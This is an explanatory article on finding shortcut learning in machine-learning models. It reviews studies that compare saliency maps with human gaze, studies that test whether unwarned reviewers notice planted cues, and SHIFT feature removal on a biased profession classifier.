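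Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders mainly missed rare features, because a feature that seldom occurs contributes little to the reconstruction error. A tag that appears on one X-ray in 10,000 could be missing from the dictionary for the same reason, even if it changes the diagnosis whenever it appears. Reviewers could then recognise every feature in the dictionary, find nothing wrong, and never see the shortcut.

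## Comparing where a model looks with where people look

A shortcut that is missing from an autoencoder's dictionary may still appear in a saliency map, a picture of the input in which the parts with high attribution scores are bright. "Where a model looks" is shorthand for these bright parts, since a network receives all the pixels at once. If the brightest part of an X-ray's saliency map is a corner that radiologists ignore, a reviewer can investigate it without naming a feature first. Researchers have tried to automate this check by recording where people look and measuring how much those areas overlap with the bright parts of the map.

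### Measuring the overlap

Researchers show people the same inputs they give the model and either track their gaze or ask them to mark the parts that matter. To turn gaze into a map, they usually place a blurred spot on each fixation, with brighter spots for longer fixations, and add the spots together.

Researchers then compute the model's saliency map, often with a method called Grad-CAM. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces coarse maps, each showing where some pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each map by how much a small increase in it would raise the score of the model's answer, then adds the weighted maps together.

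Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, proposed three measures of the overlap. A researcher cuts off each map at a threshold, which leaves a human region G and a model region S:

Ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

Saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

Intersection over union = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

Vertical bars denote the number of pixels in a region, G ∩ S is the area the two regions share, and G ∪ S is the area in at least one of them. Ground truth coverage is the fraction of the human region that the model's region covers, and saliency coverage is the fraction of the model's region that lies inside the human region.

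Suppose the human region has 100 pixels, the model's region has 50, and they share 40. Ground truth coverage is 40/100 = 0.40, saliency coverage is 40/50 = 0.80, and intersection over union is 40/110 = 0.36. Most of the model's region lies where people looked, but the model's region leaves out more than half of the human region.

Intersection over union can be the same for a model that uses only part of an object and one that uses the whole object plus background. It is 0.5 if the model's region is half of the human region, and also if the model's region is the whole human region plus an equal area of background. Saliency coverage is 1.0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

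A correct answer with all three scores at or near zero most strongly suggests a shortcut, because the model seems to have relied on something people ignored. In one of Boggust and colleagues' examples, a network correctly recognised an electric locomotive, but the part of the photograph important to its prediction was the track around the locomotive. Low scores on wrong answers can also reveal that a model relies on background, as when snow led the network to predict "arctic fox". High ground truth coverage with low saliency coverage is a weaker warning, because the model used both the object and its surroundings.

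Other measures compare whole heatmaps without a threshold, but they can contradict each other. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared gaze with the saliency maps of three types of network on bird photographs, chest X-rays and images of faces. On the X-rays, the maps from Vision Mamba, a recent type of network, scored close to the maximum on two measures of similarity to gaze, but their correlation with gaze was close to zero.

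An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose people divide their gaze 30%, 20%, 30% and 20% between the four quarters of an image, and the model's saliency is divided 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. The chi-square similarity, one of the measures on which Vision Mamba did well, is 0.96 out of 1, because both maps are spread over the whole image. The correlation is exactly 0, because the model favours one of the two quarters that people favour and one of the two that they don't.

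### Radiologists and the centre of the image

People look near the middle of almost any picture, so a map that is simply bright in the middle will match their gaze fairly well. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues found that this problem is severe for chest X-rays, which all have much the same layout.

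One study compared radiologists' gaze with two kinds of map from networks trained to assign 14 diagnostic labels. The gaze data came from recordings of five radiologists who each read the same 91 X-rays and dictated reports. One kind of map came from Grad-CAM, and the other from attention gates, which are layers that learn to emphasise some parts of the image over others.

The researchers set an upper limit by measuring how well one radiologist's gaze matched the average gaze of the other four. They set a lower limit using a plain outline of the lung area, which contains no information about disease. The correlations were 0.632 for the radiologist and 0.637 for the outline, so an ordinary correlation couldn't distinguish the radiologist's gaze from the outline.

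They therefore used shuffled metrics, which also compare each map with gaze from other images:

shuffled correlation = correlation with gaze on this X-ray − correlation with average gaze on all X-rays

The result is positive only if a map of where the model looks matches what was distinctive about the gaze on this X-ray better than it matches where radiologists usually look.

| Map compared with radiologists' gaze | Ordinary correlation | Shuffled correlation |
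|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.028 |
| Outline of the lung area | 0.637 | −0.187 |
| Grad-CAM, network without attention gates | 0.437 | −0.067 |
| Grad-CAM, network with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.029 |
| Better of two attention-gate maps | 0.359 | −0.007 |

The correction reversed the order of the two networks. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that a model's map can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's gaze is. The scores on this measure support that (0.029 against 0.028), but both are barely above zero. The radiologists' gaze patterns had little in common beyond the usual way of looking at a chest. On a second shuffled measure, where 0.5 is chance, the radiologists scored 0.558 and the best map scored 0.529.

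The best map is also a poor guide to any single diagnosis, because it averages the Grad-CAM maps for all 14 labels, including those the network didn't assign. When the researchers averaged only the maps for the assigned labels, the shuffled correlation fell from 0.029 to −0.002.

Radiologists agreed more on where to look in the 74 abnormal X-rays (shuffled correlation 0.048) than in the 17 normal ones (−0.056). In the more recent *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), five radiologists each read 41 chest X-rays. Their gaze paths had average correlations of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically, but these are ordinary correlations, not shuffled ones, so shared viewing habits may account for much of the agreement.

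### Webcam gaze and hand-marked text

For text, annotators can mark the relevant words by hand, but this is slow and expensive. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) tested whether webcam recordings of where people look could replace these marks. The data came from 126 people reading in English, 51 in Spanish and 19 in German. Each person looked for the answer to a question in a short text in which annotators had already marked the words containing the answer.

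The researchers calculated an AUC, here the probability that people looked more at an answer word than at another word in the text. Chance is 0.5, and the AUC was about 0.6 for English and Spanish and about 0.7 for German. The researchers also tested saliency maps from four language models, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a model's output back to the input words. The AUCs of these maps ranged from about 0.67 to 0.96.

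A reader has to look at many other words before finding the answer, so the models' higher scores don't mean that people used the wrong words. In the English data, the AUC was generally lower when the answer came later in the text. Webcams also record gaze imprecisely. In a control test with ten people on the same laptop, the tracker's calibration accuracy averaged 54% for those without glasses and 20% for the four who wore them.

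Gaze was more useful for comparing attribution methods. The researchers ranked five methods by how well they matched the gaze data, then by how well they matched the marked answers. The two rankings were significantly correlated in nine of the 12 combinations of model and language. A team without hand-marked text could therefore use webcam gaze to help choose a method, but the recordings are too imprecise for judging a model's use of a particular word.

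### Recognising a scene from 5% of it

A low overlap between people's gaze and a saliency map has at least three possible explanations, according to *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2024). The network may use unsuitable parts of the image, the attribution method may misidentify the parts the network used, or people may be wrong about which parts matter. The overlap score alone can't separate these explanations, so the researchers tested how much people and a network could recognise when shown only the selected parts.

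One study used 60 photographs of objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). Each photograph had four versions, each with 5% of the image visible and the rest black. Two versions showed the areas that 25 people in an earlier study had treated as relevant, one based on where they looked and the other on outlines they drew. The other two showed the areas highlighted by applying the attribution methods Grad-CAM and XRAI to an image network.

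In each trial, a participant saw a word such as "windmill", then one of the versions, and decided whether the two matched. In the first experiment, the wrong words often came from very different scenes, so people could answer by elimination. In the second, with 24 new people, the wrong word always named the most similar scene, such as "lighthouse" for a windmill. The table shows the error rates from the second experiment, where guessing would give 50%. The last column shows the share of object photographs for which the network's top five classes, out of 365, included the right one.

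| Source of the visible 5% | People's errors, objects (%) | People's errors, indoor scenes (%) | People's errors, landscapes (%) | Network correct, objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0 | 6.2 | 12.9 | 35 |
| Drawn outlines | 4.2 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 80 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 30 |
| XRAI | 7.5 | 16.2 | 19.4 | 50 |

People made twice as many errors on objects with Grad-CAM as with XRAI, and the reverse was true for indoor scenes, even though both methods were explaining the same decisions by the same network. Grad-CAM often selected the base of a lighthouse or windmill, while XRAI often selected uninformative parts of a room, such as chair seats and windows. A team that measures overlap could therefore reach different conclusions about the network depending on which method it uses.

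The network also recognised more objects from the parts people had outlined than from the parts the two attribution methods rated most important. This suggests that both methods missed evidence the network could use. However, the test has a weakness, because an image that is 95% black is very unlike the photographs in the network's training data. The network recognised no indoor scenes from any version. It also did much worse with gaze than with outlines, although people found the two about equally easy. Müller and colleagues suspect that the scattered patches in the gaze versions hindered the network.

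### Training a model with gaze

Some researchers use human gaze to change what a model learns, instead of only checking it afterwards. Li, Xue and Su (2025), in *Gaze-Guided Learning*, aimed to stop image classifiers from using misleading cues. In their example, the training images often showed people with buses and horses, so a network associated people with the labels "bus" and "horse" and made mistakes when it focused on the people.

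To build the Gaze-CIFAR-10 dataset, researchers enlarged the 60,000 small images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, and recorded where 20 people looked as they viewed the images through a headset with an eye tracker. Their model receives both an image and a path of 176 gaze positions, and combines the two before it chooses a class. They tested this design with five existing image networks.

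| Image network | Accuracy with image only (%) | Accuracy with image and gaze (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 81.2 | 84.2 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 10.8 |
| MambaOut | 83.3 | 84.0 | 0.7 |
| RegNetY | 76.6 | 82.4 | 5.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 79.5 | 85.9 | 6.4 |

Gaze improved accuracy in every case, but the experiment doesn't show that the models stopped using shortcuts. The researchers tested the models on a random split of the images and didn't alter any backgrounds, so a model that relied on shortcuts could still score well. A more direct test would use buses without people and other vehicles with people nearby.

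The gaze path may also reveal the class of the image. A person's eyes tend to follow the shape of an object, so a model could learn that a long horizontal path often means a lorry. Training a model on gaze alone would show how well the path predicts the class. The design also has a practical drawback. It needs a gaze recording for every new image, and a person who has looked at an image for five seconds could label it themselves.

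Using gaze only during training avoids that drawback but means gaze is no longer an independent check. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) describes CoGaze, a chest X-ray model pretrained with radiologists' gaze, and reports that its heatmaps agree with radiologists' gaze on validation images. This agreement shows that CoGaze learned to predict gaze, but a model can predict gaze and still base its diagnosis on a shortcut. Stefani and colleagues avoided this problem by using gaze only for the comparison.

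Training on gaze can also teach a model people's viewing habits. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) found that distance from the centre of the image drove the predictions of four networks trained on recorded human attention.

### Looking at something without using it

Comparing a model's attention with human gaze assumes that the model uses the parts of the input it attends to. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in 17 language models by studying attention heads, components that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word. The models completed patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B, and people solved the same puzzles with icons while the researchers tracked their eye movements.

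One group of heads, which the researchers call novelty heads, attended mostly to the symbol that appeared only once, such as the lone B. Their attention was positively correlated with human gaze in all 17 models, with an average correlation of 0.37. But removing them hurt performance less, on average, than removing the same number of random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads lowered it to below 50%.

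Another group of heads attended mostly to repeated symbols. Their attention was negatively correlated with gaze (−0.29 on average), yet removing them lowered accuracy by up to 11 points more than removing random heads. A team that judged heads by their similarity to gaze would therefore have approved the less useful group.

Removing the novelty heads could have had little effect because other heads serve the same function. The correlation with gaze was also strongest in patterns where the lone symbol was the right answer, and the heads that mattered most for accuracy often attended to that symbol too. Where a head attends is therefore poor evidence for or against its importance to accuracy. Similarly, only changing the input or the model can show whether a whole model relies on the regions its saliency map highlights.

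Even if a model uses the region where people look, it may rely on a different property of that region. For example, the texture a scanner leaves covers the whole X-ray, including the broken bone. If a network relied on the texture only where it covers the bone, the region it used could exactly match where a radiologist looks, with an intersection over union of 1. To find out whether the network relies on the texture or the fracture, a developer would have to change the texture and leave the fracture intact.

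A legitimate cue can also lie where people don't look. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) compared the flaws that people noticed in artificial pictures with the areas that detectors relied on. For pictures made by the image generator DALL-E 2, the two differed substantially. A detector should ideally find flaws that people miss, so low overlap is no reason to reject it. But overlap could also be low because the detector relies on a quirk of one generator, which is a shortcut because it may not appear in pictures from other generators.

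Gaze data includes many fixations unrelated to the final decision. A radiologist searches the whole chest for several possible problems. *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography* (2026) notes that even when gaze is matched to what the radiologist is saying at the time, some fixations may still belong to other findings.

The task also changes where people look. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *HSI* (2022), recorded the gaze of 20 people who first viewed 160 photographs freely and later explained why each one's label fit. Their gaze was more focused while they were explaining, though this may be partly because they had already seen the photographs. In a larger group of 62, those whose gaze ranged more widely wrote better explanations (a correlation of 0.48), so the most focused gaze isn't necessarily the best one to compare a model with.

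Where a model looks also depends on its task. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested two models on 4,887 scenes and found that their attention matched human fixations better when the models and the people had the same goal, either searching for something or viewing freely. A team should therefore record people's gaze while they do the task the model will perform.

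The saliency map can be wrong too, as the Dresden results suggest, and some heatmaps don't measure what a model depends on. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) compared heatmaps that GPT-4o generated for 33 scenes with the gaze of ten people and found a correlation of 0.52. GPT-4o produced these heatmaps as answers to a request, so they don't show which parts of a scene its other answers depend on.

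### Choosing which images to inspect

Despite these problems, overlap scores can help a team decide where to look for shortcuts. Boggust and colleagues point out that people who inspect saliency maps one at a time can cover only a few examples and often choose them haphazardly. Scoring every image lets a reviewer sort the whole dataset. In their case studies, a dermatologist and a machine learning researcher used the scores to find reasons to doubt a model, including problems that an earlier manual analysis had missed.

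Suppose a team scores 10,000 X-rays and finds 300 correct diagnoses with saliency coverage near zero. A reviewer opens 50 of them and sees that the bright area is a hospital tag in 35. The team didn't have to suspect the tag in advance, and they can now hide it and measure how much the output changes. An X-ray could reach the top of the list even if its tag appears on no other X-ray.

The team should run a test when overlap is low, but shouldn't skip one just because overlap is high. Sorting by overlap will miss any shortcut that lies on top of the object. The team also needs a saliency method that responds to what the model uses, or the reviewer will spend time on false alarms.

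This kind of screening doesn't require an eye tracker. Boggust and colleagues used boxes around objects and outlines of skin lesions. Many datasets come with such annotations, which don't include a reader's wandering gaze. Gaze is more useful when experts can't easily mark what they rely on, or when a clinic can record it during their routine work.

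## Whether reviewers notice a shortcut they were not warned about

A saliency map can keep highlighting a hospital tag without the reviewer concluding that something is wrong with the model. To test whether people draw that conclusion, researchers plant a shortcut, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and then show the model's explanations to people who don't know about the shortcut.

### Planting the cue

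Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues in images: a hospital's tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays that a network sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each cue appeared in only one class. For example, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray in the "pre-puberty" group, so a network could identify that group by the tag alone.

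A network trained on these images might still ignore the tag, so the researchers checked each one with a spurious score. They took images that had no cue and that the network put in some other class, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the class linked with it:

spurious score = number of images that switch to the linked class / number of images tested

Suppose a network correctly puts 400 untagged X-rays in the older age groups. Its score is 0.90 if adding the tag makes it label 360 of them "pre-puberty", and 0.03 if only 12 switch. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

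A network that changes its prediction for half the images falls between the cut-offs, so the experiments provide little evidence about partial reliance on a shortcut, which may be harder to notice. A team can also use the score outside these experiments to test any cue that it suspects and can add to an image.

### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, TCAV scores for named concepts, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. They made three comparisons:

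- **Known cue:** they compared the spurious model's explanation of an image containing the cue with an ideal explanation that points only to the cue. High similarity is good.
- **Unknown cue:** they compared the spurious and normal models' explanations of images without the cue, which may be all that an unwarned reviewer looks at. High similarity is bad, because the spurious model then looks normal.
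- **False alarm:** they compared the two models' explanations of images with the cue. High similarity is bad, because the normal model then seems to rely on the cue too.

For saliency maps, they measured similarity with SSIM, a score of how alike two images look. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays. All four methods use the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output. The last row shows a second test for false alarms, comparing the normal model's map with an ideal map of the tag alone.

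| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal model's map and the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they highlighted it only somewhat less when the model did not. On the dog photographs, the normal model's plain gradient map matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than the spurious model's did (0.71). A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore reject a sound model. Adding or removing the tag and rerunning the model would show whether the model relies on it.

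Guided backpropagation found the known tag best but also gave the most false alarms. Earlier research found that methods of this type produce much the same map even when the network's later layers change. If the map hardly depends on what the network learned, reviewers can't use it to tell whether the network uses the tag.

The results for unknown cues are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag, but by their own scale, three of the four methods produced only weakly similar maps for the normal model and the model that had learned the shortcut. This difference is little help to a reviewer who has only one model. Two normal models trained from different starting points may also produce different maps, so the measure would need that comparison as a baseline.

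All four methods failed on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew where it was. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between the maps and the blurred area was only 0.13 to 0.21.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it missed the blur. It gave no false alarms. To simulate an unknown cue, the researchers tested only six parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist. Their scores did not differ significantly between the spurious and normal models. A reviewer who tests only concepts like these can therefore miss a model's reliance on a tag.

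Rankings of training images have a similar limitation. More of the top-ranked images are tagged when the model is spurious, but only if the reviewer picks a tagged X-ray to test, and the reviewer still has to notice the pattern. One common quality check counts how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image. Its score even improved when the model was spurious, probably because a tag that appears in only one class pulls more images from that class to the top.

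The researchers also tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts, so nobody has to name the cue. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### Would people deploy the model?

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, because similarity scores can't show what a person would decide. About half the participants had trained a machine learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with one kind of explanation or none, and rated how likely they were to recommend deploying it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

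| Explanation | Normal model, unwarned | Spurious model, unwarned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Reviewers who were not warned about the shortcut gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. All three differences were statistically significant. The explanations made reviewers more hesitant, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. The median fell to 2 only when reviewers had both a warning and TCAV scores.

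With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the unwarned reviewers lowered their ratings only for the spurious model, which suggests they noticed something about it. With influential training images, they lowered their ratings for both models, so the images seem to have caused general doubt. A team that counts only outright rejections would miss the lower ratings with SmoothGrad and TCAV. It could instead run more tests whenever a rating is hesitant, although it would then also test some sound models.

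A difference of one point is weak evidence, however. Warned reviewers who saw no explanations gave the spurious model a 4 and the normal model a 3, the wrong way round. Medians on a five-point scale also don't show how many people in each group would have stopped the deployment. A team running its own version of this test would learn more from the share of reviewers who reject each model.

### Signs of a shortcut that people cannot see

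People may miss a shortcut because the explanation contains no trace of it, or because they can't recognise the trace. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) separated these possibilities by replacing the human reviewer with a trained classifier.

The experiment used 100 networks trained with a planted cue and 100 trained without one, all on simple computer-generated shapes. The cue was a small square, a stripe or faint noise over the whole image. A separate network, the classifier, learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind. It then had to decide from the explanations of the remaining 30 of each kind which networks had learned the shortcut. The Explainer Divergence Score is the share it gets right, so 50% means it found nothing useful in the explanations. The ranges below cover the three cues.

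| Explanation | dSprites, flat shapes (%) | 3dshapes, shapes in a room (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 72–83 | 99–100 |
| Influential training images | 80–89 | 68–87 |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74 | 57–72 |

The most surprising results came from images that lacked the cue and did not belong to the class linked to it. On 3dshapes, the classifier still identified the spurious networks from their saliency maps at least 98% of the time, though Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person. On dSprites, the classifier was right only 59 to 69% of the time.

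These results complicate the claim that explanations are ineffective for unknown shortcuts, but they don't contradict the study of 200 people. The classifier was trained on explanations from 70 networks with the same planted cue, each labelled as spurious, and a team with an unexpected shortcut has no such examples. It could train a detector for tags, stripes and other common cues, but the experiments don't show that a detector trained on one cue would detect another. The experiments also used much simpler images than X-rays.

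Cardozo and colleagues make a stronger objection to the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a simplified test, they gave the known-cue measure perfect saliency maps and maps of pure noise. The perfect maps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965, so a high score can be almost meaningless without a random baseline. The classifier scored 82% on the perfect maps and 51% on the noise.

### Asking people to predict the model

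People may be better at noticing a shortcut if their task is to work out what the model is doing rather than decide whether to deploy it. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their screening. Each participant studied five images with the model's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps, then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without maps. They did this three times, with new examples each time.

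The researchers measured how useful a method was by dividing the accuracy of people who had studied its maps by the accuracy of people who had seen no maps:

utility = accuracy after studying with maps / accuracy after studying without maps

The study used three tasks. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. In the third, a standard network often confused two species of fox. One group in each task saw maps unrelated to the model, to check whether any coloured picture would make people concentrate harder. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the last round.

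| Maps during study | Huskies and wolves (%) | Leaves (%) | Foxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |

Grad-CAM had a utility of 84.1/62.9 = 1.34 for the husky model in this round. Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion (which covers parts of the image to see how the output changes) significantly improved people's predictions of the husky model. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes.

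Colin and colleagues think the difference arises because a saliency map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the map highlights the snow and not the husky, the location reveals the shortcut. If it highlights a fox's ear, people still don't know whether the model uses the ear's shape, colour or texture. In support of this explanation, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike.

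The husky result is good evidence that people can learn a visible shortcut from saliency maps, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose examples so that the model got half of them wrong, which meant people could see huskies labelled as wolves and had a reason to look for another rule. A reviewer who inspects a random sample from a model that is right 95% of the time would see few such mistakes. Participants also had to predict only the model's answers and did not have to decide whether its rule was acceptable.

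*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an earlier husky experiment in which significantly fewer people trusted the model after seeing explanations that highlighted the bias. It also describes an experiment with 41 people in which a misleading explanation made users 9.8 times more likely to trust a model, although the model's wrong decisions were the same. People seem to respond to what an explanation contains, so one that leaves out the shortcut can do harm.

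A team can't choose the best map for its reviewers by automatic scores alone. Colin and colleagues compared their results with a common test of faithfulness, which deletes the pixels a method ranks highest and measures how much the model's output drops. Some methods that did best on this test were among the least useful to people.

### Doctors and unsafe advice

Specialists can check an explanation against their own knowledge, so they might catch errors that other people miss. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, recorded where 19 intensive-care physicians looked while they treated a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. Each physician saw six cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. After prescribing, the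 physicians saw a recommendation from a fictional AI system on a screen, with four explanations, and could then revise their doses. The recommendation was safe in four cases and dangerously high or low in two.

The physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times in the unsafe cases and 704 times in the safe ones. Almost all of the difference came from fixations on the recommendation itself. They fixated on an explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, which was not a significant difference. Nagendran and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations helped physicians reject the unsafe advice. How useful physicians said an explanation was also did not correlate with how much they looked at it, so a satisfaction survey is not a reliable way to find out whether reviewers use the explanations.

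This is weak evidence that explanations don't help. Going from 75 to 94 is an increase of about a quarter, and the researchers calculate that 19 people were too few to detect a difference reliably. More importantly, each case had the same explanations whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them more closely would not have revealed whether the advice was safe. The unsafe doses were also extreme enough for a physician to recognise without any explanation. A shortcut usually produces plausible answers, so a better test would use a plausible dose with an explanation showing that it was based on something irrelevant.

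Other medical studies suggest that explanations can make matters worse. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested written explanations, saliency maps and both together in a clinical task. Explanations with correct content misled people into agreeing with the AI when its answer was wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that biased models could fool clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, even when the clinicians saw explanations. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that the clinician has to understand what the explanation means.

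### Whether newer explanations do better

Recent results show that clearer explanations can help people notice a bad feature, but extra detail can distract them from it. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) gave 83 people a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. The researchers didn't warn participants about this rule.

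One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores. All the information was true, but none of it revealed which features the model used. For example, the profiles gave the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

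People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other two groups. Nobody worked out the full rule. A model that always predicted a pass would have been 94.8% accurate, slightly better than this model's 93.7%, though that figure may have sounded impressive.

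These results show that a reviewer's confidence can rise with the amount of information on the screen, even if none of it is relevant. A page that shows the model's accuracy, the size of the dataset and the patient's details, but no test of what the model depends on, could have the same effect. The results don't show that a good explanation would fail, because Correll and colleagues designed these explanations to be unhelpful.

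*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) found that better charts can help people notice that a model is unfair. The study showed 818 people, mostly non-experts, a loan model that used five features, including sex, and favoured men. Each participant saw the model's decisions on a series of applicants. Two of the applicants differed only in sex, but just one got a loan.

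Some charts, such as those made with SHAP, explicitly showed how much each feature had pushed the decision up or down. With others, people had to infer this from graphs or rules. The average comprehension score was 39.0 with the explicit charts and 23.5 with the others. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, mainly because they were more likely to see it as biased. In a follow-up experiment, making the same information explicit improved people's detection of bias by only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

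These participants had some warning, because after every decision they answered a survey question about whether the model included potentially discriminating factors. The bad feature also had a name everyone understood. A bar labelled "sex" in a loan model is much easier to question than a bright patch on an X-ray, so the result applies better to tables of eye-tracking metrics than to unnamed features in an image network.

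Counterfactuals may also be easier to use than saliency maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 118 people, none of them clinicians, understood a model significantly better with counterfactual images than with two kinds of attribution map. They also trusted the model more, which is a drawback if it relies on a shortcut. In another experiment in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not significant.

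The form of a counterfactual matters too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature importance scores, counterfactuals that give single values, and counterfactuals that give intervals. Only the counterfactuals with intervals significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation. The study did not test whether people could find a shortcut.

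The audio method of Bolaños and colleagues produces a list of possible cues in words. Such a list removes one of the main obstacles in the planted-shortcut experiments, because nobody has to suspect the cue first. But an unwarned reviewer who reads "laughter" under "applause" still has to realise that laughter might be a shortcut and ask for a test without it.

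## Removing rejected features and retraining

Once reviewers reject a feature, a team can delete it from the trained model, retrain the model without it, or change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the answer. With a table of eye-tracking metrics, a developer can drop a column and retrain, but the remaining columns may carry the same information. In the example of the two clinics, fixation durations could reveal which eye tracker was used. An unnamed feature inside a network has no column to drop, so developers have to change the network's activations or its training examples.

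### SHIFT and the profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a deletion method called SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits* and tested it on a classifier that uses short biographies to label people as professors or nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. No test on data with the same split could have shown whether the classifier used gender or profession.

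The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Find the sparse autoencoder features that most affect the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person read the texts that activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features by setting them to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still switched off.

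For the first step, the researchers estimated the effect of switching off each feature:

effect = m(x with the feature set to 0) − m(x)

Here m is the classifier's loss, −log(probability of the right answer), so a positive effect means the feature had been helping. Rerunning the model for every feature would take too long, so the researchers approximated the effects from gradients. The 67 features with the largest effects formed a circuit. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women.

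They tested the result on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Gender accuracy in the table is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means it ignores gender.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
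| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

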